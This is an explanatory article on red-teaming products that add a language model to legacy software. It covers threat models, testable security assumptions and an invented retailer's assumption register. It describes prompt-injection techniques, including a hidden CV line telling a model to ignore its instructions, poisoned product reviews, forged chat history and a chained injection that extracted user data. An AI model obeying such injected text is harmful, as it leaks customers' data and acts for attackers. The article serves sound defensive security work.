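# Red-teaming to test the security assumptions of software that contains a language model

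## Threat models, security assumptions and red teams

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether its defences work. Armies red-team their war plans, and companies red-team their computer networks. More recently, software makers have begun to red-team products that contain a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

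Companies build many of these products by adding a model to software they already run, such as a shop or a payroll system, so that people can use it in ordinary language. The existing code is legacy code, whether it is twenty years old or six months old, because developers wrote it before the model was added and with different assumptions about who would call it and with what inputs. Adding the model makes some of those assumptions false even though the code hasn't changed, and a red-team exercise is a way to find out which ones.

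### Four questions about a system

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what its owners rely on to stop them. Many teams write one by answering the four questions in Adam Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Shostack settled on their wording between 2006 and 2014.

For example, an online shop might have a page where customers look up their orders. A team asking "What are we working on?" would list a web form, a server program that receives an order number from it, and a database of orders. Teams often draw this as a data flow diagram, with boxes for the parts and arrows for what passes between them. One answer to "What can go wrong?" is that a stranger could read other people's addresses. One answer to "What are we going to do about it?" is to make customers log in and have the server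 check that the order belongs to the account. "Did we do a good job?" is harder to answer without testing the system.

Shostack at first meant the last question as a fairly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found some threats, and filed and fixed the bugs. A team can pass that check and still have a flaw in its login. He has since widened the question to whether the work was effective and efficient, and he counts fewer or milder findings from security tests over the long run as evidence. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* sets a slightly lower standard, a "good enough job".

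Red-teamers answer the question by trying to read a stranger's address. *Question 4*, guidance from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the non-profit organisation MITRE, includes this kind of test among the sources of feedback but rates a periodic second review of the threat model above it. Reviews and attacks catch different mistakes. A reviewer may notice a database, added last year, that a red team busy with the login would never find. But reviewers who share a false belief with the people who wrote the threat model will probably overlook it, while an attacker has no reason to share that belief.

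### Assumptions and trust boundaries

A security assumption is a statement that the threat model relies on without proving it, and that would open a route of attack if it were false. The order page relies on several, one of which is that the order number the server passes to the database is only an order number.

Suppose the server builds its query by pasting whatever the customer types into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A customer who types 10442 gets that order, but one who adds a fragment of SQL after the number may get the whole table. This is SQL injection, an attack in which a database executes part of the attacker's input as a command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the value to the database separately, so that the database treats the value as data whatever it contains. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection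 (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this as an example of a fix that removes the underlying confusion between data and commands.

A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. In the shop, it lies between the browser, which the customer controls, and the server, which the shop controls. Programmers put their checks at this boundary and reasonably leave them out of code further inside. For example, the function that fetches an order from the database may accept any number and return any order, because the only code that calls it has already checked the login. This is a second assumption, and it is more fragile than the first because it depends on code elsewhere.

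A trust boundary drawn on a diagram is not necessarily defended. At Microsoft, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, "security boundary" has come to mean a boundary that the company has defended robustly over a long period. A red team needs to know which kind it faces, and it needs a written register of security assumptions, each of which a test could refute.

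### The parts of the product

Suppose the shop now adds an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. A customer types a message into the user interface, a chat window. The product's code places the message after standing instructions from the developers, which describe the assistant's job and what it should refuse. The product then performs retrieval, which means it fetches documents that look relevant, such as the returns policy or product reviews, and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them.

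The model takes in all of this and generates a continuation, which may be an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, meaning a function, service or command that the product lets the model call. The tools connect to the legacy code and the databases, including the function that fetches any order for any caller. The tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle can repeat. A model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools is an agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts stored memories, monitoring and the human operators as parts of such a system.

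GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, drew an early diagram of this kind, with three trust boundaries around the model. One separates it from users and outside content such as websites and emails, another from the functions on the server, and the third from private data. The first boundary needs guarding in both directions, because someone who can steer the model's output can use it to attack the person who receives it. For instance, if a chat window inserts model output into the page unchecked, an attacker can use that output for cross-site scripting, in which the victim's browser runs the attacker's script as part of a web page the victim trusts.

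GTKlondike, a security consultant, also wrote out the assumptions behind the diagram, which few people do. One is that the surrounding application follows the standard advice of OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, so the analysis leaves out traditional flaws. This assumption is reasonable for a first sketch, but in a product built on legacy code it is one of the first to test.

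### Why old assumptions fail

Unlike a database engine, a language model cannot reliably keep commands and values apart. It receives the developers' instructions, the customer's message and the product reviews as one stream of tokens and predicts the next token. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the tool can hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

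Developers can label untrusted text, train models to give the developer's instructions priority, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that these methods all impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) are a little more hopeful in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They expect layered defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, an older attack in which oversized input spills into neighbouring memory. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, on David C's account, the repairs for buffer overflows enforce the separation of data from instructions that a model lacks. The dispute matters less for planning a test, since Bullwinkel and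 colleagues themselves advise assuming that a model with untrusted input can produce any output.

A model's output also varies between runs. The same input usually triggers a conventional flaw every time, but a model may refuse an injected instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the attack will keep failing. Testers therefore repeat their attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that reach the attacker's goal. The legacy code also receives more varied input. For years the order page called the fetching function with one number in one format, but the model writes its own arguments, which will include some that no programmer thought to try.

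The largest change is in who can influence calls to the fetching function. The function was safe because only the order page used it, after checking the login. Now the model calls it too, and anyone who can put text in front of the model has some influence over the call, including the customer in the chat window and a stranger who wrote a product review last month. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it uses its high privileges on behalf of somebody with lower ones. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the tools.

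He therefore puts more weight on deterministic controls than on guardrails. A guardrail is an instruction, filter or second model meant to stop a model from accepting or producing something harmful. For example, a developer might tell the assistant never to discuss other people's orders. A deterministic control is a limit that ordinary code or infrastructure enforces however the model responds, such as a database account that lets the assistant read only the current customer's rows. That limit still applies after a successful injection.

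Adding a language model to software can bring back weaknesses that already had good fixes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that SQL injection takes a new form when a model writes the query from a request in plain language. Parameterised queries protect a value inside a command that a programmer fixed in advance, and this protection is lost when the model writes the whole command. Remote code execution, an attack that lets an outsider run code of their choosing on somebody else's machine, can return in a similar way. GTKlondike's example is a product that passes model output straight to a function that executes text as a program.

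Other old weaknesses can be exploited without the model. Server-side request forgery makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf, often to internal addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this weakness in a video-processing product that included a generative model. The cause was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component, so testing the model would not have revealed it. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made video file.

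Ordinary practice makes the legacy side easy to overlook. Shostack advises teams to ask what they are working on now, because analysing everything already built reopens old decisions and slows the work. He knows that some threats appear only when parts combine, but he thinks that ever wider views produce less that a team can act on. This is sensible for most changes, but a team that adds an assistant is working on the assistant and not on the fetching function, which someone else has already finished. Adding the assistant changes who can reach that function even though its code stays the same, and a threat model confined to the new component may never record the change.

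### Scans, penetration tests, benchmarks and red teams

A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to achieve an attacker's goal against a whole system, to test whether its defences and assumptions hold. People use the term loosely, which harms buyers of security tests. *Red Team Definition*, which the British testing body The Cyber Scheme drew up with industry, attributes part of the confusion to a belief that red-teaming is simply a better penetration test.

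In a vulnerability scan, an automated tool looks for known weaknesses and lists them, but nobody tries to exploit them. A scan of the video product might well have flagged the old FFmpeg version. A scan of the shop would not discover that a product review can trigger a refund, because no list of known weaknesses includes that one.

In a penetration test, skilled people exploit weaknesses within a scope that the client defines, often one application or one part of a network. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, recommends such tests especially when an organisation is moving from older technology to newer. NIST treats the red-team exercise as an extension of the penetration test that also covers the organisation's business processes and may include deceiving its staff. The Cyber Scheme emphasises avoiding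 detection, so that the exercise also tests the defenders' response.

Penetration testing and red-teaming differ mostly in where they start. A penetration tester starts with a component and looks for flaws in it, while a red team starts with a goal, such as getting another customer's address, and takes any permitted route to it. In one Microsoft operation, the early steps were useful mainly because they enabled later ones. The testers used prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions, then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script calling those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data.

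A model benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers, which makes it easy to compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard benchmarks and red-teaming as complementary, because red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no existing dataset measures, in the setting where people will use the product. A benchmark scores only the model, so two shops using the same model would have the same score even if only one of them had a function that returns any order to any caller.

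### From war games to software

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The role gradually widened from playing the enemy to criticising one's own side. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and the US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the attacks of September 2001.

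In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional vulnerabilities and for inputs crafted to cause errors in machine-learning classifiers. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, the team increasingly tested products that connected a language model to tools, databases and outside sources. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

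Military red-teaming questioned the assumptions behind a plan while there was still time to change it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has lost some of that purpose and now focuses too narrowly on the model.

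## Writing assumptions so that a test can refute them

People who write threat models make many assumptions but often leave out the details a tester would need to check them. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) covers 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one product, an online service that produces and delivers invoices and payslips. (STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as tampering with data or pretending to be somebody else.) About 59% of the assumptions were used to rule out a threat, so a false one could lead the team to dismiss a real threat. The writers stated the effect on the threat model for only about 30% of the assumptions, and only about 9% mentioned an attacker, even indirectly.

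One entry read "passwords are encrypted". A tester can't tell which passwords the writer meant, who the encryption should stop, or what would happen without it. Another writer assumed that delivery reports would be useless to an attacker, although the reports show who has received and opened a document. Students wrote 91 of the 96 models, in sessions of two and a half hours, so professional teams may do better. Of the five experts' assumptions, 58% left out the effect on the threat model, compared with 70% of the students'.

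Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording which threats each assumption rules out, so that a team can reopen those threats if the assumption proves false. For a red-team exercise, the record also needs to name an attacker, a trust boundary and an event that would count as failure.

### From a diagram to a sentence

Writing testable assumptions starts with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to draw the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. For a product with a language model, the diagram should show how the product's code assembles the model's input, which outside sources feed into that input, and which tools the model can call. It should also show where a person has to approve an action and how the product enforces that approval.

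Legacy code may have no design documents. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy on its recent work for clients, found that companies generally had no register of their AI applications or of the hardware, software and networks these depend on. A team without such records has to reconstruct the diagram from source code, network settings and logs. This is slow, but it may reveal connections that nobody remembered.

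Next, the team marks every trust boundary. The one around the model's input is easy to miss because it lies inside the product's own code. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) describes a product that joins pieces of text, including a username, an account balance and the customer's question, into the model's input with line breaks. If a customer can put a line break in their username, they may be able to add a line that gives a false balance. Such a username could be in a database for years without causing harm if the older code only displayed it.

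Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, marked eight security boundaries in the design of a healthcare assistant and treated every flow across them as a possible attack route. This method is thorough and produces a long list of possible routes.

For each flow across a boundary, the team then asks what the programmers who wrote the receiving code assumed. The shop's order-fetching function, for example, relied on a login check made elsewhere. Programmers rarely write these assumptions down, but the team can often infer them from missing checks in the code or learn them from the people who maintain it.

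Brauchler, in an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, suggests treating the model itself as an attacker. The team imagines that a hostile person has taken the model's place in the diagram and can send anything the model could send. If the code behind it would still be safe, the model's behaviour doesn't matter at that boundary; otherwise, the team has found an assumption about that behaviour.

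Brauchler also thinks a product should deny a model anything it would deny an attacker. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that looks up orders, because an attacker shouldn't see any orders. A workable version lets the assistant access only what the current customer may see. Like GTKlondike, he leaves out traditional flaws, so a team with legacy code has to ask the same question about the flows that bypass the model.

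The last step is to write the assumption as a sentence that specifies the attacker, the boundary and the failure. An example is "A customer logged in to one account cannot use the chat window to make the order system return any part of another account's order." The attacker is a logged-in customer, the boundary lies between the assistant and the order system, and the failure is the return of somebody else's data. To test it, the team can place a made-up order in a second account and check whether attacks from the first account make the order system return any part of that order. "The chatbot is secure" is too vague to test this way, because a tester who gets the assistant to swear could claim to have refuted it, and a developer could reply that swearing isn't a security problem.

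Some assumptions sound precise, but no test can refute them as written. "The assistant resists prompt injection" names an attack but doesn't say what the attacker must achieve for the assumption to be false. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant end its answer with a silly phrase, testers can't tell whether that counts as a failure. "The assistant has appropriate access" can't be tested either until somebody lists which access is appropriate.

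The better entry uses the strict word "cannot" so that a single successful attack refutes it. Nobody expects a guardrail to be perfect, so an entry about guardrails needs a number instead, such as the highest attack success rate the owner will accept. Each entry also needs a person responsible for it. Shostack's template for recording assumptions, as Van Landuyt and Joosen describe it, has fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to talk to and who is following up.

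### The register of an invented retailer

This example uses an invented retailer, a fuller version of the shop described earlier. The retailer has added a chat assistant to an order system that its programmers wrote twelve years ago.

The chat window runs in the customer's browser. It stores the conversation there and sends all of it with each new message, because the model keeps no memory between calls. A new program, the chat service, assembles the model's input, including any relevant product reviews, and sends it to a model that an outside company runs. The model's tools can look up orders, issue refunds and change delivery addresses. They reach the old order system through one shared account, which can read and change every order.

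Customers can also upload photographs of damaged goods, and an old image converter shrinks the photographs before staff look at them. The chat service logs every conversation, and support staff read the logs on an internal web page.

The retailer's assumption register has eight entries.

| Entry | Assumption | Attacker and boundary | Event that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The conversation history is genuine. | A customer who alters what their browser sends to the chat service | The model receives an invented earlier message as if the assistant or the retailer had written it. |
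| A2 | Text the model reads cannot direct the product. | A stranger whose product review enters the model's input | The assistant takes an action that the review asked for and the customer did not. |
| A3 | What the model passes to old code is safe for that code. | A customer who influences the values that the model sends to the order system | The order system runs a command, or a query, that its programmers did not intend. |
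| A4 | Output is inert when displayed or logged. | A customer or reviewer who influences text that later reaches a browser | The browser of a customer or employee runs a script, or contacts an outside address, because of that text. |
| A5 | Older components can be reached only as intended. | Anyone on the internet who can send a request or upload a file | A request reaches the order system without passing the login, or an uploaded file makes the image converter contact an internal address. |
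| A6 | The assistant can do only what its user may do. | A logged-in customer who uses the assistant's tools to reach the order system | The customer sees or changes another account's order, or gets a refund that the ordinary order page would refuse. |
| A7 | A manipulated assistant has no secrets and no route out. | Someone who fully controls what the model produces, and tries to get data out of the chat service | The attacker obtains a working password or key, or a planted piece of text arrives at a server outside the retailer's control. |
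| A8 | The guardrails hold. | A customer who rewords a forbidden request many times in the chat window | The assistant complies in more than the agreed share of attempts. |

Most of these assumptions were reasonable before the assistant existed. The order system could rely on the format of an order number (A3) because a web form had already checked it. Staff could open the logs safely (A4) because the logs contained only dates and error codes. But A1 came with the assistant. The developers chose to keep the conversation in the browser, perhaps to avoid needing a database, and this gave the user control over the record of what the assistant had said.

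The weaknesses in this invented example are not unusual. In several of Mandiant's tests, a chatbot's order lookup was vulnerable to SQL injection, and the testers retrieved records from the order management system.

A6 and A7 are worded on the assumption that the attacker already controls the model. If A6 covered only an assistant that was following its instructions, a single successful prompt injection would make it useless, and the retailer would learn nothing from testing it separately. As written, A6 can hold when A2 has failed. A malicious review might cause the assistant to request a stranger's order, and the order system might still refuse because the order belongs to another account. The retailer would then know that text the model reads can manipulate it, but that the order system limits which orders it can retrieve.

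Two assumptions can also fail together and cause harm that neither failure would cause alone. Suppose a review gets the assistant to look up the current customer's own address. A6 still holds, because the customer is entitled to see that address. But if the assistant can also send the address to an outside server, A7 fails too, and the reviewer learns where the customer lives.

### Ranking the entries by harm

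A red team won't have time to test every entry with equal care. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm an attack could do and working backwards to the ways of causing it, because this is more likely to find problems that matter. In its guidance on threat modelling, Microsoft similarly tells teams to decide early what the product must never do. The retailer might decide that its assistant must never give one customer's address to another, pay a refund to a stranger or let an outsider run commands on the order system.

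A stranger could try to get the address by asking the assistant for an order from another account (A6) or by putting SQL in an order number (A3). They could call the old order system directly if it were open to the internet (A5). They could also plant an instruction in a review and wait for the victim to ask about the product (A2), but they would then need a way to get the address out, either through the victim's browser (A4) or from the chat service itself (A7). If the assistant confirms customers' identities in conversation, a forged history saying that it has already done so might help (A1).

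Nagaraja and Bahsi draw such routes as attack–defence trees. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches show what the attacker must do to reach it. Some steps are alternatives, some are needed together, and some must happen in order. In their simplest example, the goal is to leak patients' records. The attacker must first gain control of the model's input, either as a malicious user or by intercepting messages, and then carry out a prompt injection. Each defence is attached to the steps it makes harder, so the tree shows which routes it affects.

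Nagaraja and Bahsi then estimate how easy each route is using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating software flaws. Their healthcare trees often came down to a few main routes with the same weak points, so it makes sense to look for an entry that appears on many routes. The scores deserve less trust, because Nagaraja and Bahsi have to supply their own assumptions wherever an attack on a language model has no counterpart among catalogued flaws. They also cite earlier work which found that the system gives different attacks on language models nearly the same score when it rates them in isolation.

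Microsoft's AI red team uses a simpler scheme to describe an attack, recording the system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. Here is the scheme applied to A6.

| Part of the scheme | A6 at the retailer |
|---|---|
| System | The chat assistant, its tools and the order system |
| Actor | A customer with an ordinary account |
| Techniques | Ask the assistant what its tools can do, then use direct prompt injection to make it look up an order from another account |
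| Weakness | The order system checks the shared account of the chat service but not the identity of the customer |
| Impact | The attacker learns another customer's name, address and purchases |

Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the techniques more finely. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method used at that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps that would reproduce the attack. Where possible, they take the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE's two public catalogues, ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems in general and ATLAS for attacks on AI. The scheme works equally well for attacks that use no AI technique. For the flaw in the video-processing product, for example, the procedure was to scan the services in use, make a malicious playlist file, upload it and watch the response for details of internal resources.

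The scheme describes attacks that have already been carried out, but before a test the weakness is only a guess. It is usually the opposite of the assumption. A6 is the assumption that the assistant is limited to what its user may do, so the suspected weakness is that nothing limits it. The actor doesn't have to be hostile, since a customer who mistypes an order number and sees a neighbour's address has refuted A6 by accident.

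The retailer still has to rank the entries. A common method is to multiply the impact of a failure by its likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for products with very many users, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking by impact alone and using likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

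Deliberate attacks give a small company a better reason to rank by impact than the volume of its conversations does. If the retailer's assistant had 20,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would occur only about once every 50 days. But an attacker can try a thousand wordings in an afternoon and keep the one that works, so the failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker.

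On this basis, the retailer would probably test A3, A5 and A6 first, because the failure of any of them could expose the whole order database. A8 would usually come lower, since a guardrail should have a firmer control behind it. It would move up where the guardrail is the only control, as may be the case for stopping the assistant from promising a customer a discount that doesn't exist.

### Fears that do not fit the product

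Mandiant describes a company whose leaders had heard of model theft and of training data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the data a model learns from. They were worried about both and asked the security team to develop defences. But the company's application only sent requests to a model run by an outside provider, so the company had no model to steal or training data to poison.

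Mandiant gives a much more ordinary example of a real flaw, in which developers had stored a chatbot's conversation history in the browser's history. An attacker with access to the user's device could therefore steal or tamper with the conversations without breaking into the company's servers. At the invented retailer, such tampering would refute A1.

Mandiant reports that it often saw this gap between feared and actual risks, but it gives no count, and it sells the assessments in which it found the gap. The case is still a good argument for writing assumptions in full. Anyone writing an entry about model theft would have to name the boundary a stolen model would cross, and would find that the model was already outside that boundary.

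The leaders' worry about poisoning had some basis, though. An outside provider could have trained its model on poisoned data, and a company that depends on the model assumes this didn't happen. The company can't inspect the training data, so it might write an entry about something it can observe, such as whether the model still passes the same tests after the provider updates it. If outsiders can edit documents that the product retrieves, they can also plant harmful text without touching the training data, which A2 covers.

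### Methods and tools that suggest threats

Several methods are meant to derive the threats to such a product from its diagram. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on a real system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports with the help of a language model. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The three methods were the AI-as-a-Service framework, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI. Only ThreatFinderAI has its own software tool.

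The researchers compared the results with OWASP's list of ten main risks for applications built on language models, nine of which were relevant to this system. They found the same four of the nine with ADMIn and with ThreatFinderAI: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. With the AI-as-a-Service framework, they found three of these four, but not prompt injection.

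None of the methods identified improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it), excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires), weaknesses in outside components, or leaks of the developers' instructions. These risks correspond roughly to A3 to A7 in the retailer's register. A retailer that relied on these methods would have had good help with what enters the model but very little with the old code behind it.

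The researchers examined only one system and had to judge for themselves which threats matched which OWASP risks. They analyzed only the processes that used the model and the data flowing directly into and out of them. That may explain part of the gap, because the harm from unchecked output often appears in a component further along. A team that limited its analysis in the same way would also leave those components unexamined.

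Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. So the developers did learn something from the methods, although they had only read about them.

Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, proposed a tool that uses a language model to write the threat model. The tool takes a data flow diagram and project documents, retrieves relevant entries from catalogues of threats, has the model write the threat model and then checks the quality of the result. They had only tried a simple version with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, which replied to vague instructions with a question about which catalogue to use. They also pointed out that researchers had no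 agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They used two applications deliberately built with many flaws for training, and counted how many of the known flaws the tool anticipated from the design alone. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in the output described it or the condition that made it exploitable. For comparison, they ran the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, an established program that applies STRIDE to a diagram.

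| Application and input | ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5 | Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud application with 7 known flaws | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application with 63 known flaws, diagram only | 46 | 35 |
| VulnBank, with some project documents added | 54 | not run |
| VulnBank, with further documents added | 52 | not run |
| VulnBank, both sets of results with documents merged | 58 | not run |

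VulnBank includes an AI customer-support assistant with ten known flaws. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, while ThreMoLIA covered them all in its best configurations. Microsoft's tool did well on older kinds of flaw, fully covering those in session management (how a website keeps track of who is logged in) and in the browser.

Comparing 58 with 35 overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage. The merged result combines two configurations and draws on documents that Microsoft's tool didn't have, so 46 against 35 is the fairer comparison. Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves. Their measure doesn't penalise a tool for suggesting threats that have no matching flaw, so a tool that listed every catalogued threat would score very well. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise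 an unusual design.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* compares the output of three older models, o1, o3 and Sonnet, with 745 known threats across a larger set of 24 system descriptions. The models sped up the work and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

The evidence supports using such a tool for a first draft, especially if nobody on the team knows the attacks on language models. There is weaker evidence that a tool can find the assumptions made by the programmers of a private, twelve-year-old order system. AzureGoat and VulnBank are public training applications with many well-known kinds of flaw, whereas the retailer's shared account may not appear in any document the tool receives. Somebody also has to rewrite the tool's output before a red team can use it. For a threat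 such as "SQL injection in the order lookup", they have to decide who could attempt it, where the value enters the old code and what the database would have to do for the test to count as a success.

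## Setting the scope, access and rules of the exercise

The retailer now has a register of assumptions to test. Before the attacks begin, it has to decide what the testers may attack, how much they may see and when they must stop. A poor choice can make the product look safer than it is. For instance, testers who never reach the old order system can't refute an assumption about it.

### The model alone or the whole product

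A red team could test only the model, by sending it prompts and reading the answers, or it could attack the whole product.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the software around it. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Every paper about AI red teams described exploiting an AI component, but none described scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. None of the conventional teams exploited an AI component.

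Sinha and colleagues also think AI red teams neglect realistic threat models. Their main example is research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Critics say this research often doesn't specify the attacker, ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search, and pursues small gains in attack success rate. A retailer could make a similar mistake by spending a week getting its assistant to reveal a returns policy that is already public on its website.

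Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to start when someone first proposes the product. At that point, the team can still ask whether, for example, an assistant needs a refund tool at all.

The number of papers is weaker evidence of what commercial testers do, because researchers can get access to a model much more easily than to a company's order system, and companies have little reason to publish attacks on their own products. In 2025, Mandiant tested retail chatbots, invoicing platforms and agents that answer questions about service tickets, so some testers already attack whole applications. OWASP has published criteria to help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offerings, so narrow services are evidently on sale too.

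Testing a model by itself makes sense when the harm is the text it produces, whatever software surrounds it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes red-teaming as attacking a model with prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content, which suits a regulator concerned with what children see online. Testing the model alone is also practical for a company that supplies it to thousands of products and can't test each one. Model-level tests are inexpensive, and testers can run thousands of them without accidentally triggering real actions such as refunds.

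Some people argue that AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software. They add that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that suitable controls can keep a system safe even if its components are not. Testing the model alone would miss both effects. Majumdar and colleagues want to test both the model and the whole system, using the results of each to guide the other, though they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically.

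OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) also covers both levels, with model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and analysis of how the system behaves when it runs. The retailer should test the whole product, because seven of its eight assumptions depend on code around the model. Only the assumption about guardrails (A8) is mainly about the model, and testers could examine it separately at low cost.

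### What the testers can see and which copy they attack

The testers can work from the outside, with only what an attacker would have, or the retailer can give them source code, settings and logs. Working from the outside shows what a stranger could discover, and it tests more fairly whether the retailer's staff would notice an attack. But an exercise may last two weeks, while an attacker can take a year, so testers who spend most of their time guessing how the chat service works may never get to the old code behind it.

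Logs are especially useful here because the assistant's answers are poor evidence of what it did. It may refuse a request after the chat service has already looked up the order, or report a refund that was never made. The order system's log shows whether the lookup or the refund took place.

Testers who can read the source code can explain most of the product's behavior, though not why the model followed one instruction and ignored another. They might learn in an afternoon that the order system checks the shared account and ignores the customer's identity, which could take days to work out through the chat window. For a product with legacy code, this access is usually worth the loss of realism. The testers can still carry out each attack by a route open to a real attacker, and record any step that relied on inside knowledge.

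The retailer also has to choose between the live system and a staging copy, a separate installation where developers try out changes. Testers can delete orders on the copy or crash its image converter, then restore it the next morning. But the copy may differ from the live system in the places being tested. For example, its shared account may have fewer rights, or its developers may have switched off a filter that got in their way. Majumdar and colleagues point out that live systems also face different loads and less predictable users.

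A sensible compromise is to run most attacks on a copy of the system and repeat a few harmless ones on the live system. The testers first compare the settings of the two installations, such as the model version, standing instructions, tools, database rights and network rules. If a live test uses a malicious product review, the testers should attach it to a product that ordinary customers can't find, because a real customer's assistant might otherwise read it.

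### Which attackers to play

Sinha and colleagues recommend basing attacker profiles on records of real attacks and on the system's own monitoring data. A retailer with a new assistant will have few such records, but its register already lists several attackers. Each attacker's profile needs a realistic starting point and a limit on what the tester may use.

| Attacker | Starting point | Off limits | Main entries |
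|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | An ordinary account and the chat window | Staff pages | A1, A3, A4, A6, A8 |
| Author of a review | Permission to post a review | The victim's chat window | A2, A4 |
| Stranger on the internet | No account | Any login | A5 |
| Support employee | A staff login that opens the conversation logs | Administrators' passwords | None yet |

The limits prevent misleading results. Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a review and then asks the assistant to "do what the review says". The assistant may obey, but this only shows that it follows a customer's request. A proper test of A2 needs a second tester, who hasn't seen the review, to play the customer and ask an ordinary question about the product.

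The employee has no entry because the retailer considered staff only as possible victims. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. The retailer could add an assumption that support staff can't use the conversation logs to find addresses they aren't otherwise allowed to see. This assumption could easily be false, because customers can type anything into a chat window, including their addresses.

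### Starting with a manipulated model

The testers can assume from the start that an attacker already controls the model. Otherwise, they could spend their first week looking for a prompt that makes the assistant request a stranger's order. Network testers do something similar in an assumed-breach exercise, which may begin with a working login on an employee's laptop.

A tester replaces the model with a small program that sends whatever tool requests the tester types. The chat service handles these requests as it would the model's. The tester logs in as one customer, requests the record of an order from another account and checks whether the order system returns it. Because no model is involved, this test needs far fewer repeats than a test of prompts.

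If testers replace the model during the exercise, the replacement must use the same connection as the model. For example, suppose a chat service passes the model's requests to an order system. A tester who calls the order system directly bypasses any checks in the chat service and may report a failure that no attacker could cause by manipulating the model.

This method turns Brauchler's advice to treat the model as an attacker into a practical test. It also fits the recommendation by Sinha and colleagues that designers shouldn't rely on the model being perfectly secure. Its results last longer too, because a model update from the provider may stop a successful prompt from working but won't change what the shared account can do.

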